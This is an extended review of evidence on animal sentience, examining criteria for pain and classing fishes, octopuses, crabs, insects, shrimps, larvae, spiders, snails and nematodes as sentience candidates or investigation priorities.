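An animal might pass several tests without feeling anything. Mason and Lavery (2022) warn in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* against measures of sentience that non-sentient systems can also satisfy. Their examples are spinal cords disconnected from the brain, plants and protozoa, humans in unaware states, and decerebrate mammals and birds, which have had their higher brain regions removed or disconnected. Between them, these systems can approach or withdraw from things, distinguish between stimuli, and react less strongly after a painkiller.

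Fischer and colleagues apply the eight criteria to cases such as an unconscious human, who has nociceptors, integrative brain regions and connections between them, and responds to painkillers. The person therefore meets four criteria, enough for "substantial evidence of sentience". This weakens the criteria less than it may seem, because the review team wanted to know whether a kind of animal can ever feel, and humans can. In the same way, a dog's being under anaesthetic would not be evidence against sentience in dogs.

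Decerebrate animals are a more serious problem. Decerebrate rats can protect themselves flexibly, and decerebrate cats can learn simple associations. Someone who thinks the midbrain supports sentience might think these animals could still feel something if the operation left enough of the midbrain working. But anyone who is sure they feel nothing must accept that an animal can meet criteria 6 and 7 without being sentient.

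Fischer and colleagues reply that the framework was never meant to provide proof. This is a good defence of using the criteria, but not of giving each one the same weight. If decerebrate animals can learn simple associations, that learning should count for less than a behaviour they never show.

The review team has since made criterion 7 harder to meet. Schnell and colleagues require more than learning to link two stimuli that occur together, since humans can apparently do this unconsciously. They look for abilities such as reversing a learned rule or linking events separated in time. Birch, Burn and colleagues did not accept a 2016 report of associative learning in plants, because its statistics were weak and a later attempt to repeat the result failed.

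### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding up criteria makes most sense when each provides independent evidence, but some of these overlap. An animal cannot have connections between its nociceptors and its integrative brain regions unless it has both, so any group that meets criterion 3 also meets criteria 1 and 2. Meeting those three is enough for a rating of "substantial evidence", even without any behavioural evidence. In a foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether animals that meet criterion 4 tend to meet criterion 8, since both involve responses to pain-relieving drugs.

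One experiment can also support several criteria. The team used Crook's octopus study as evidence for criteria 4 and 8, and it was relevant to criteria 3 and 6 too. A flaw in such a study could lower several ratings at once.

The ratings also extend results from a few species to whole orders or other large groups. The review team defended this by pointing out that much of the evidence about mammalian sentience comes from laboratory rats, yet nobody would declare sentience unknown in every untested mammal. The comparison is reasonable when the species are similar in the relevant ways, but Fischer and colleagues suggest they may not be in the order containing bees, wasps and ants. Most of the evidence about that order comes from fairly large social bees and wasps, while most of its species are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps.

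### Three proposed refinements

Fischer and colleagues suggest three changes, mainly to reduce false positives without missing many more sentient animals. The first is to distinguish between a feature that researchers have looked for and failed to find and one that nobody has looked for. At present, neither adds to the total. They would treat good negative results as evidence against sentience, but would not make any feature compulsory, because that could exclude sentient animals. This change would have altered only one of the insect ratings published in 2022, the one for bees and their relatives on criterion 8.

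They would also weight the criteria and the quality of the evidence. For example, valuing pain relief might be worth two points and associative learning one. Robust evidence would earn all of a criterion's points and weak evidence a quarter of them. Weak evidence that an animal values pain relief would then earn half a point, and robust evidence of associative learning would earn one point.

The review team avoided numerical weights because they would be partly arbitrary. Fischer and colleagues accept this, but argue that numbers would make disagreements easier to see. Assessors could change a disputed weight and check whether it affected the decision. But they would need a new threshold, because "five of eight" would have no clear meaning if some criteria were worth more points than others.

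The third refinement is to use evolutionary relationships to decide how far a result should extend. Nobody has the evidence to rate fleas, as an order, for nociceptors. But fleas are closely related to flies, and every insect studied so far has at least some of the genes involved in nociception, so it is reasonable to infer that fleas do too. The review team already made a similar inference about nautiluses, and this refinement would apply that reasoning more systematically.

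Other traits change too quickly to be inferred from related species. Within a single subfamily of bees, complex social living has evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times. If a marker of sentience were equally changeable, we could infer little about related species from a result in one. Fischer and colleagues expect the three refinements to affect which precautions are warranted for insects, but probably not whether any are warranted.

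### Looking beyond pain

Even with all these refinements, the criteria would mainly test for pain, and a captive animal that is never injured could still have a bad life. Schnell and colleagues explain that the criteria focus on pain because most of the available experiments do.

*Dimensional welfare beyond pain* (Lane and Clayton, 2026) proposes using the eight criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, then drawing up a profile of what else might matter to it. The profile has five dimensions, taken from an earlier framework by Birch, Schnell and Clayton: how rich an animal's perception is, how richly it experiences things as good or bad, how unified its experience is, how its experience connects over time, and whether it has a sense of self.

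Research on octopuses suggests what such a profile could contain. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (Mather, 2022) describes an animal with rich perception and a central brain that makes decisions, even though many of its neurons are in its arms. It also discusses behaviour that seems to involve the future, such as carrying a coconut shell to use later as a shelter. A keeper who took this seriously would consider whether a tank gave an octopus enough to perceive, explore and use, as well as whether anything in it could cause injury.

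The profile cannot replace the eight criteria, because it describes what an animal's experience might be like if it has any. Carrying a shell might also require less foresight than it appears to. But many improvements to a tank are cheap enough to try while researchers investigate these questions. Lane and Clayton want the law to set standards of care for octopuses, crabs and other sentience candidates, with experts advising on the standards and regularly reviewing them.

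## Animals classed as sentience candidates

Birch put four groups of animals on his 2024 list of sentience candidates. Together they include most named animal species, because one of the groups is adult insects.

| Group | Relatives left off the list | Main grounds for including the group |
|---|---|---|
| All adult vertebrates | Young and larval fishes | A midbrain that all vertebrates share, and the behaviour of some fishes |
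| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish (the coleoid cephalopods) | Nautiluses | Learning, care of wounds and responses to pain relief |
| Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps (the decapod suborder Pleocyemata) | Penaeid shrimps | Trade-offs, learning and brain regions that combine the senses |
| All adult insects | Larvae | A brain structure that all adult insects share, and the behaviour of bees and fruit flies |

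### Fishes

Few people doubt that mammals can suffer, so the debate about vertebrates mostly concerns fishes, of which there are more than 30,000 species. In one experiment, goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food, and whether they did so depended on how strong a shock they expected and how hungry they were.

Experimenters have worked mainly with goldfish, trout and zebrafish. All three are teleosts, the group that makes up about 96 per cent of fish species. Very little behavioural evidence exists for sharks, rays, lampreys and hagfish. Birch thinks some writers are probably wrong to claim that sharks and rays cannot feel pain because they lack nociceptors. At least three studies have found the type of nerve fibre that carries sharp pain in humans, and a 2022 study of sharks found the type that carries lingering pain, with fibres that responded to harm around the head. Birch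 speculates that sharks might feel pain only around the head. A shark can let go of prey that hurts its mouth, but most sharks have to keep swimming to breathe, so they could not rest an injured tail.

For these less-studied fishes, Birch relies mainly on anatomy. Merker ties sentience to a system centred on the midbrain that models the animal's movement through its surroundings and prioritises its needs. Even lampreys have the relevant brain regions, although it is uncertain whether these have the same function in every fish. Panksepp also gave the midbrain a central role, but stayed agnostic about fishes because nobody had stimulated the relevant regions to see whether emotional behaviour followed. Birch considers the anatomical evidence sufficient to class these fishes as sentience candidates. An expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority made a similar judgement in 2005, when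 it recommended protecting lampreys and hagfish used in research.

### Octopuses

The best-known evidence about octopuses comes from Crook's 2021 experiment, in which pygmy octopuses came to avoid a chamber where Crook had confined them after injecting them with acid. The chambers were marked by spots or stripes on the walls. Crook injected eight octopuses with acid in one arm and seven with salt water, then confined each to the chamber for 20 minutes. Crook tested their preferences again some hours later.

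Birch responds to the objection that the octopuses had merely linked the pattern on the walls with the acid, which an animal could do without feeling anything. He argues that simple conditioning would make the pattern trigger the usual response to acid, scraping at the skin, but the octopuses instead changed where they chose to be. He takes this as a sign that an octopus's brain keeps track of how good or bad different places are, which on Merker's theory is the kind of processing that produces sentience.

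All the octopuses injected with acid groomed the spot with their beaks for the full 20 minutes and removed a small patch of skin. Lidocaine stopped this behaviour and silenced the nerves running from the arm to the brain, which otherwise stayed active for more than half an hour after an acid injection.

The study's weakest claim is that the octopuses valued pain relief, because Crook did not include the control group that Schnell and colleagues later called for. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) lists the same limitation. But the missing control does not affect the evidence that octopuses avoided the acid chamber, tended the wound and received signals from it for a long time. They would remain strong candidates even if a better-controlled experiment found that they did not seek out lidocaine.

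### Crabs, lobsters and crayfish

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely abandon one unless another is available. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews a series of experiments that used electric shocks to find out what would make them leave. In the first, the shocks came every two seconds and grew steadily stronger. Crabs in the species of shell they prefer stayed until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, while crabs in a less preferred species left at about 15 volts. If leaving were a simple reflex, the quality of the shell should have made no difference.

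In a later experiment, the voltage rose by one volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the shock reached 25 volts. In water with no added smell, 95 per cent of the crabs left, compared with 80 per cent when the water smelled of a harmless animal and 41 per cent when it smelled of a predator.

Some crabs received weaker shocks and stayed in their shells. They were then quicker to move into a new shell than crabs that had received no shocks, even when the experimenters waited 24 hours before offering one. A determined sceptic could suppose that the smell of a predator merely dampens an escape reflex in crabs as they are shocked, but a reflex is a less plausible explanation for this longer-lasting effect.

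Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, tested decisions that relied on memory. Shore crabs normally hurry out of bright light into a dark shelter. After receiving shocks in the shelter, they were less likely to go back in, especially if the shocks had been strong and the light outside was fairly dim. Other results are mixed. Shore crabs learned to choose a safe shelter over one that gave shocks when the two stood side by side, but they were equally likely to enter either when they met the shelters in alternate trials.

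After a series of shocks, crayfish avoided the brightly lit arms of a maze, but a drug used to treat anxiety in humans made them willing to explore those arms again. The effect of the shocks had almost disappeared after an hour. Birch describes the crayfish as being in an "anxiety-like" state because the experiment cannot show that they felt anxious.

Birch extends the results to the rest of the suborder partly because these animals share brain regions called hemiellipsoid bodies, which combine information from different senses and have a role in learning and memory. In the coconut crab, each one contains about 250,000 neurons. These regions are much smaller in penaeid shrimps, which is one reason he does not count those shrimps as candidates.

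### Bees and fruit flies

Insects are the hardest test of Birch's standard, because for most of the twentieth century entomologists reported that insects hardly react to severe injuries. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues described a locust that kept eating while a mantis ate it, and insects that walked on a crushed foot without easing the pressure on it. The researchers knew of no insect that protected an injured part of its body.

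Birch finds these reports striking but inconclusive. Clusters of nerve cells outside the brain might control an insect's responses to injury while its brain still produces feelings of frustration or reward. The early entomologists were also more cautious than their examples suggest. V. B. Wigglesworth was sure that insects could feel pain from the right stimulus, and he thought high temperature was the clearest case. Eisemann and colleagues endorsed his advice that researchers should, where possible, inactivate an insect's nervous system before injuring it.

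Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) used heat as the stimulus in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*. They tested 41 bees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always contained a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two contained 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group of bees. Coloured squares marked the two kinds of feeder. After the bees had fed with all the feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the two feeders that always contained the 40 per cent solution to 55°C.

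When all four feeders contained equally sweet solution, the heated pair's share of feeding visits fell from half to about three in ten. When the cool feeders offered weaker solution, the bees visited the hot ones more. As the experiment went on, the bees made fewer landings without drinking, which suggests that they were using the feeders' colours or positions to decide where to go. If so, they were weighing heat against sugar before they felt the heat or tasted the sugar, whereas the hermit crabs could already feel the shocks. The evidence for the trade-off was not overwhelming, since chance alone would produce a result at least as strong about 4 per cent of the time. Gibbons and colleagues say the behaviour is consistent with pain but does not formally prove it.

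Researchers have also begun to fill the gap that Eisemann and colleagues described. In 2017, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* noted that there were no reports of bees grooming an injured body part for long because of the injury. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues have since reported self-protective behaviour in bumblebees, in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024).

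Some of Birch's evidence about insects concerns working memory rather than pain. Honeybees searching a maze with many arms avoid the arms they have already visited. They can also remember a colour they saw at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and choose the branch with the same colour. In humans, information usually seems to enter working memory through conscious experience, but some experiments suggest that people can also retain cues they never consciously saw.

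Fruit flies are capable of trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another after a gap in time. In a 2022 experiment with visual cues, a distraction during the gap disrupted the flies' learning, as one would expect if the task required attention. The flies also seemed to use a different brain mechanism than they do when the two events overlap. But in the human version of the task, people must learn to blink at exactly the right moment to block a puff of air, and nobody has yet shown that insects can time a response this precisely.

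Other researchers look for signs of mood. An experimenter might train bees to expect a reward after green and a punishment after blue, then show them a colour in between. Bees that have just had unexpected sugar are more likely to respond to the intermediate colour as if they expect a reward. Some behavioural biologists regard such biases as the best available test of mood in animals. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) offers the simpler explanation that unexpected sugar increases a bee's appetite and makes it more willing to try anything. Experiments in which stress makes bees more pessimistic are harder to explain this way, although stress could reduce a bee's motivation without making it feel bad.

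### The central complex

All this evidence comes from a few species. Birch's case for the rest depends on an argument about the brain in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (Barron and Klein, 2016). Barron and Klein start from Merker's view that the vertebrate midbrain, with some connected regions, builds a simulation of the animal's moving body and its surroundings. They hold that this representation of the world from the animal's own perspective is enough for subjective experience. They then argue that structures in the insect brain, particularly the central complex, serve a similar function. They conclude that if both claims are true, insects have experiences too.

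The conclusion requires R5, which many researchers reject. R5 is the position that a very different brain could produce experience by doing the same job as the midbrain. In a commentary, Mallatt and Feinberg (2016) mostly supported the argument, but thought its main weakness was its reliance on contested parts of Merker's theory.

In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue against Merker's theory. Removing the visual part of the midbrain in rodents and primates had only modest effects on their sight, whereas damage to the visual cortex makes people blind. Merker also relied on children born without most of their cortex, who still respond to some of what happens around them. Key and colleagues object that Merker recorded impressions of five such children without measuring how much cortex they had left or formally testing their senses.

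They propose instead that a brain feels a stimulus only if it monitors its own processing of that stimulus. This monitoring, they say, requires circuits that predict the results of the processing and further circuits that predict the output of the first set. They argue that the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections to do this for signals of injury, and conclude that fruit flies and insects with similar brains cannot feel pain.

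Key and colleagues' criticism of Merker is a good reason to have less confidence in midbrain theories. But they accept that their own model may be deficient and say they have not proved that insects feel nothing. They argue against people who think there is already enough evidence to say that insects have experiences, whereas Birch claims only that insect experience is a realistic possibility. They also describe part of the midbrain in fishes as "non-feeling", so an official who found their argument decisive would also have reason to drop fishes from the list.

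### From a few species to a million

After the bumblebee experiment, Gibbons, Birch and others reviewed several hundred studies of insects against the eight criteria, covering adults and juveniles in six orders. Barrett (2024), one of the reviewers, reports in *New frontiers in animal welfare science* that adults in the order of flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did adults in the order of cockroaches and termites. Crabs had met five in 2021. Adults in the order of bees, wasps and ants met only four.

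Scientists know more about how fruit flies and American cockroaches respond to harm because both are standard laboratory animals for research on nociception. This does not mean that cockroaches are more likely to be sentient than bees. The reviewers found no research for many of the other ratings, so new studies could change the scores considerably. Birch's group at the London School of Economics is still working on the subject, and LSE's *Invertebrate Sentience* page lists a policy report on insects as forthcoming.

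Even a high score for fruit flies would not settle what to think about an untested beetle. The insect biologist Shelley Adamo objected to Birch's earlier proposal on these grounds in *The "Precautionary Principle"* (2017), arguing that it is problematic to extend a conclusion about one species to a whole order. Adamo also asked Birch to try his approach on a controversial case.

Birch partly agrees with this objection. He says nobody should assume most insects share the learning and memory of bees, because hardly anyone has tested them. But he thinks the central complex is different. The brains of the about one million known insect species share a broadly similar layout. The neuroscientists Daniel Turner-Evans and Vivek Jayaraman report that the structures of the central complex have survived 500 million years of arthropod evolution, and that individual neurons remain remarkably similar across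 species.

Sharks and lampreys are on Birch's list of sentience candidates because they share midbrain structures with goldfish and trout, the fishes that researchers have tested. Untested beetles similarly share a central complex with bees and fruit flies. Birch thinks it would be a double standard to generalise from brain structure in fishes but not in insects, so he includes every adult insect. Including them makes the list at least twenty times longer, and perhaps more than a hundred times, since there are only about 45,000 vertebrate species and millions of insect species may still be undiscovered.

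A shark has a vertebrate midbrain, so it could be sentient if either R4 or R5 is right, while a beetle could be sentient only if the more permissive R5, or perhaps R3, is right. Someone might therefore consistently accept the shark as a sentience candidate and reject the beetle. But they would have to say that R5 is too weak to guide policy, because on Birch's standard one credible theory is enough to keep the possibility of sentience open.

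The second half of his definition, which requires evidence rich enough to guide precautions, has a more serious problem. A shared brain structure might show that a beetle could suffer, but not what would hurt it or how to prevent that harm. For honeybees, *Honeybee Sentience* (Bava, Formato and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting hive inspections to five minutes at busy times of day and restricting how far beekeepers transport colonies. But Barrett notes that people who farm or manage insects have little guidance on the insects' welfare needs in any setting, and most insect species have received no such attention.

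Birch concedes that consistency "can cut both ways". Someone who finds it hard to accept a list with a million insects could instead remove the sharks, rays, lampreys and hagfish. These fishes, and all insects except bees and fruit flies, would then become investigation priorities wherever human activity puts their welfare at risk. This alternative fits his definition better than his own proposal, because so little is known about how to protect most insects. He thinks the choice should not matter too much in practice, because he would also give investigation priorities some protection.

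Some critics think it would be hard to live with the consequences of classing insects as sentience candidates. Hurn and Badman-King (2026) point out in *The 'insect challenge'* that almost every aspect of modern human life involves harming insects. Birch replies that precautions need only be proportionate, and that nobody is likely to think drivers should give up their cars to spare the insects that hit the windscreen.

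Scientists who study insects have mostly responded by calling for more experiments. In a commentary on Birch's book, Macri and Giurfa (2026) suggest investigating insect consciousness through trace conditioning, emotional states and brain organisation. They argue that uncertainty should encourage new experiments rather than prevent them. Macri is already testing honeybees for trace conditioning and a state resembling fear. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka and colleagues (2025) review further evidence on attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other, but accept that insect consciousness is still not formally certain.

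### The New York Declaration

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness resembles Birch's list but is broader. It includes all vertebrates and, in the text Barrett quotes, "at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". It therefore covers nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, and it makes no exception for larvae.

The declaration could include these animals because it makes a weaker claim. It concerns any conscious experience, not only experiences that feel good or bad, and including an animal does not require enough evidence to design precautions for it. A scientist can therefore sign the declaration and still agree with Birch that a penaeid shrimp is an investigation priority.

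The declaration's support for including insects helps Birch's case because it shows that many other researchers take the possibility of insect sentience seriously. This support is not wholly independent, since Birch helped write the declaration. It also does not settle whether all adult insects belong on his list, because the signatories did not have to consider whether anyone knows enough about a particular insect to protect it.

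## Animals classed as investigation priorities

Birch lists five groups of invertebrates as investigation priorities: penaeid shrimps and their close relatives, insect larvae, spiders, gastropods (snails and slugs) and nematode worms. People farm, keep or experiment on animals in every group, so all five meet the requirement that human activity affects them. Each group's place on the list then depends on whether research could plausibly make it a sentience candidate, and the evidence is more developed for some groups than for others.

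| Group | Placement in 2024 | Main evidence and its date |
|---|---|---|
| Penaeid shrimps and their relatives | Investigation priority | Brain anatomy (2020), ratings on the eight criteria (2021), seminar on how shrimps process injury (2026) |
| Insect larvae | Investigation priority | Brain development in fruit flies (2010), wound-tending in caterpillars (2023) |
| Young insects with no larval stage, such as cockroach nymphs | Not listed | Seminar on motivational trade-offs (2025) |
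| Spiders | Investigation priority | Detours and memory in jumping spiders (2014–2020), face recognition (2025) |
| Gastropods | Investigation priority | Simple learning in sea slugs and pond snails (1979–2011) |
| Nematode worms | Investigation priority | Trade-offs between food and danger (2016), analysis of the mechanism (2025) |
| Bivalves | Neither | Escape responses and other flexible behaviour (1981–2022) |
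| Plants | Neither | Flexible growth (works from 2022 and 2023) |
| Single-celled organisms | Neither | Reports of avoidance learning (1906, cited again in 2021) |

### Penaeid shrimps

The 2021 review team had high confidence that penaeid shrimps have nociceptors, one of its eight criteria. It had medium confidence that drugs or neurotransmitters change the shrimps' response to harm, and low or very low confidence about the other six criteria, which few experiments had tested.

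Penaeid shrimps have hemiellipsoid bodies, the brain regions that combine information from different senses in crabs and lobsters. The neuroscientist Nicholas Strausfeld and colleagues stained the brains of crustaceans from thirteen lineages and found these regions throughout the decapods. In the whiteleg shrimp, the most important farmed species, they were miniature and poorly differentiated. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, so a region tends to shrink over evolutionary time when the animal no longer gets much use from it. The team therefore gave penaeids a low rating for integrative brain regions.

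To explain the shrinkage, Rebecca Meth and colleagues suggest that the size of the hemiellipsoid bodies depends largely on how much information about smell they receive. Wild whiteleg shrimps live in murky water, where seeing in dim light matters more than smelling, and their visual centres are large. If this is right, the small regions may reflect a weak reliance on smell and be little evidence of whether the shrimps can suffer. Birch also raises the possibility that some crustaceans lost the sentience their ancestors had, but this would be very hard to establish while scientists disagree about what would show that an animal is not sentient.

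These shrimps differ less from the candidates than the labels suggest. Caridean shrimps, a different group, are candidates largely because of their brain anatomy and because they belong to the same suborder as crabs and lobsters. In 2021 they met just two criteria, nociceptors and integrative brain regions, and the review found no better evidence about what they learn or whether they value pain relief.

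Penaeid shrimps could become sentience candidates if recordings showed that their small hemiellipsoid bodies still combine information from several senses, or if whiteleg shrimps passed the behavioural tests that crabs have passed, for example by accepting stronger shocks to keep a better shelter. The Insect Welfare Research Society's *Virtual Research Seminar Series* includes a June 2026 talk by the marine biologist Jesi Gibbs on behavioural and neurochemical evidence that shrimps integrate signals of injury. The 2021 ratings lacked this kind of evidence, although a result from a caridean shrimp would add little to the case for penaeids.

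Practical knowledge may also improve. In October 2025, the Insect Welfare Research Society (2025) circulated a call from the Arthropoda Foundation for research on the welfare of whiteleg shrimps and giant tiger prawns in commercial settings. The foundation was offering grants of up to $10,000, or $50,000 for exceptional projects. Such research could help provide evidence rich enough to guide precautions, which is the second half of the definition of a candidate, even if it did not make sentience look more likely.

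### Larvae and other young insects

Adult insects are on the candidate list because of their central complex, and larvae are not because theirs is unfinished. Larvae grow through stages called instars and shed their skin between them. A black soldier fly larva has six instars, and a mealworm has between nine and twenty-four. In fruit flies, anatomists can identify an immature central complex in the third instar, the last before metamorphosis, but the structure becomes far more elaborate during metamorphosis.

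The fruit fly's timetable can't be applied directly to a mealworm, because the number of instars varies so much. Even within one species, the answer may depend on the larva's stage, since a larva about to become an adult has a more developed brain than one that has just hatched. Birch says that adults are more likely to be sentient than larvae, and late larvae more likely than early ones, but he does not think the evidence supports much more than that.

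The behaviour of insect larvae gives some reason to investigate them further. Wigglesworth reported that a caterpillar nipped with forceps shows no sustained agitation. But *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (2023) describes caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm moth that appear to tend the exact site of an injury to a proleg, one of the fleshy abdominal legs. This is the kind of behaviour criterion 6 requires. Researchers have also traced the nerve pathways that respond to intense heat in fruit fly larvae, although nociception is weak evidence by itself.

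Companies mostly farm larvae other than caterpillars and fruit flies. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a review, finds that most experiments use fruit flies and other standard laboratory species, and that data on black soldier flies and mealworms are limited. Few studies combine behavioural tests with recordings from the nervous system, so it is hard to tell a reflex from a response that the brain controls. Browning and Veit also identify gaps in knowledge about the welfare of black soldier flies.

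A promising experiment would test late-stage black soldier fly larvae on a task that a reflex could not solve, such as learning to avoid a place where they had been hurt, while recording from the developing central complex. A positive result would make sentience in late-stage larvae a more realistic possibility. It would be much weaker evidence about newly hatched larvae, so assessors might put the species in different categories at different ages.

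Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates and insect larvae as investigation priorities. Cockroaches have no larval stage, so this classification leaves out their young, called nymphs. A nymph looks like a small adult, and experimenters can give it much the same tests.

The Royal Entomological Society's *Insect Welfare and Ethics 2023 programme* lists a talk by David Fisher, a biologist at the University of Aberdeen, on how the cockroach *Blaptica dubia* trades off food against shelter. In November 2025, Fisher gave a seminar that the Insect Welfare Research Society advertised as including the first evidence of motivational trade-offs in juvenile insects.

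If the finding holds up, it supports treating cockroach nymphs like adult cockroaches, though assessors would still need to check what the nymphs were weighing and whether they relied on memory. The finding is less relevant to fly larvae, whose brains have yet to go through metamorphosis, but it weakens any general assumption that young insects are too simple to make such choices.

### Spiders

Spiders have a brain region called the arcuate body, which integrates information and partly resembles the insect central complex. The most suggestive behaviour is that of *Portia*, jumping spiders that seem to plan detours. Fiona Cross, Robert Jackson and colleagues put spiders on a platform overlooking two walkways to their prey, one of which had a gap too wide to jump. The spiders scanned both and reliably took the unbroken walkway. Cross and Jackson think the spiders mentally simulate the routes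 before setting off.

Louise Barrett, a critic of this interpretation, thinks three rules could explain the spider's behavior. The spider keeps scanning in one direction until it sees a break in a horizontal line. When it sees one, it scans the other way. It then walks in the direction it looked in most. A spider following these rules would usually end up on the right walkway without representing the journey.

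Cross and Jackson reply that the rules do not explain why *Portia* takes the shorter walkway when neither has a gap. A critic could add a rule about length, and the exchange could continue for some time. In rats, brain recordings have helped strengthen the case for simulation, so recordings from *Portia* might be more useful than another walkway experiment.

Cross and Jackson also tested the spider's memory. They let *Portia* get into position to attack, hid the prey behind a shutter for 90 seconds, and then revealed either the same kind of prey or a different one. The spiders were much less likely to attack if the prey had changed. They may have remembered the original prey, or, because a spider adjusts its posture to its target, they may have detected a mismatch between their posture and the new prey.

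Tarantulas have been studied much less in the laboratory, although many people keep them as pets. Kurt Sladky, a professor of zoological medicine, reports that they pull away from a hypodermic needle and then rub the injection site. Fairly high doses of opioids reduce their responses to harmful stimuli. Birch treats these reports as anecdotes, which can strengthen the case for investigation but cannot make an animal a sentience candidate.

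In November 2025, the Insect Welfare Research Society highlighted evidence that *Phidippus regius* jumping spiders recognise one another's faces. This adds to the evidence that spiders can learn and remember, but a spider could recognise a face without anything feeling good or bad to it.

Birch would like researchers to give spiders the tests that changed opinions about other invertebrates, including tests for place avoidance and trade-offs, and the mazes used to study working memory in bees. Place avoidance looks especially useful. If a tarantula learned to avoid a chamber where it had been hurt, and a painkiller prevented this, keepers would have a better reason to take its suffering seriously and some idea of how to relieve it.

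### Snails and slugs

Birch first considers gastropods as possible additions to the class of sentience candidates. The sea slug *Aplysia* has 10,000 to 20,000 neurons, and its brain consists of three pairs of ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, arranged in a ring around the oesophagus. Some of these cells are so large that one can have the same volume as a fruit fly's entire brain, so brain volume is a poor guide to complexity.

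Gastropods certainly learn. *Aplysia* can learn to withdraw its gill in response to a stimulus that overlaps in time with a harmful one. Experimenters have produced the same learning in preparations that retained only one ganglion and some of the organs around the gill, so it doesn't require a whole brain. One team reported trace conditioning in pond snails, which would be more impressive because the animal must link two stimuli separated by a gap. But the first stimulus was a smell in the water, and the experimenters created the gap by rinsing the snails for 15 seconds, so some of the smell may have remained when the second stimulus arrived.

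There is firmer evidence of operant conditioning, in which an animal does something more often after a reward or less often after a punishment. Sea slugs bite more if biting brings a reward. Pond snails surface for air when the water is low in oxygen, but do so less often if experimenters punish them for it.

This evidence looks stronger beside a study by Lina Skora and colleagues, in which people apparently could not learn a simple operant task from cues they did not consciously see. The result puzzled the researchers because supposedly unconscious animals such as sea slugs manage operant conditioning. Birch questions whether the slugs are unconscious, but he also points out that the human task was harder, because people had to learn different responses to different cues while the slugs only had to do more or less of one thing.

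Björn Brembs and colleagues showed that the easier task requires very little nervous system. They removed the ganglia that control a sea slug's mouth and obtained operant conditioning in them, and then in single neurons taken from those ganglia. A neuron fired more often after a signal that stood in for a reward. This kind of learning is therefore not evidence that the slug can feel, unless a single neuron can feel too.

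Classing snails as sentience candidates would require stronger evidence, such as a snail coming to prefer a place where it had received pain relief, or learning a different response to each of several cues. Nobody has looked for such evidence systematically, even though interest in snail farming is growing in the UK and elsewhere. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds it wonderful not to know whether a snail in the backyard is conscious, but Birch finds it deeply frustrating because someone may soon have to write rules for snail farms.

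### The dispute over nematodes

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists use as a laboratory animal, has 302 neurons. About 185 of them form a ring in its head that researchers increasingly call a brain. In 2020 the philosopher Liz Irvine argued that this worm satisfies many of the pain criteria. For example, it makes trade-offs, crossing a surface that dries it out to reach an attractive smell only if it is hungry enough.

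The worm's trade-off is finely graded. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe experiments that put a harmful barrier of copper or fructose between the worms and diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. The worms crossed more often when the smell was stronger, the barrier was weaker, or they had not eaten for a few hours. Superficially, this looks much like a hermit crab weighing a shock against the quality of its shell.

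Irvine's argument implies that either the criteria give a worm with 302 neurons a serious claim to sentience or they are too easy to meet. Birch would accept the first conclusion if he had to, since he does not think it absurd to regard any animal as sentient. But he denies that the worm meets any of the criteria except the one on nociceptors. In his 2024 reply, he argues that hunger simply makes the worm less sensitive to danger, most likely through a single inhibitory connection from a neuron that registers hunger to one that detects the threat.

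Brown and Birch give a fuller account, and the circuit turns out to be slightly more complicated:

1. One pair of neurons detects the diacetyl and favours going forward, while another detects the fructose and favours turning back.
2. The signals meet further along, sometimes in a single neuron, and the worm moves according to their weighted sum.
3. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the danger signal. Hunger suppresses this loop, so the worm becomes more willing to cross.
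4. Other signals can make the neurons that detect food smells more sensitive.

The circuit is more complex than "one inhibitory connection", but still nothing in it seems to represent food, danger or the worm's own condition. Diacetyl attracts the worm directly, whether or not food is nearby, and hunger adjusts the strength of the signals, so an engineer could build something similar with two sensors and a dial.

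Birch keeps nematodes on his list because the reply does not show that they feel nothing. The worm's brain combines information from different senses and has a form of sleep-wake cycle. Some evidence suggests that the worm can also learn to associate places with what happens there. Irvine thinks such learning is what makes a trade-off informative about sentience, and Brown and Birch largely agree. The worm's case would be much stronger if it remembered where food and danger lay and weighed them before sensing either.

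### Whether the reply raises the bar for other animals

Barr and Elwood reason that a pure reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs, so a response that varies with hunger or other motives must involve some higher-level interaction between motivational systems. But the worm's response to fructose varies with hunger, and a few neurons are enough to produce it. Anyone who accepts Birch's reply must therefore require more evidence from crabs and bees than varying responses, which is a stricter standard than some researchers have applied to trade-offs.

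Some of the crab evidence looks weaker under this stricter test. The smell of a predator might keep shocked hermit crabs in their shells just by dampening their response to the shock, much as hunger dampens the worm's response to danger. The effect of shell quality is harder to explain this way. Crabs judge a shell's size, weight, colour and fit, using sight, touch or memory, and a single connection between two neurons is unlikely to combine all this information.

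The evidence for bees is stronger still. In a follow-up experiment with only ten bumblebees, the feeders held no sugar, but the bees chose where to land in the same pattern as before, so they had to be using memory. Gibbons and colleagues point out that this reliance on memory set their result apart from the trade-offs researchers had described in other invertebrates. The debate about bees continues, and Nityananda describes a model designed to identify which features a trade-off must have before it supports claims about insect pain.

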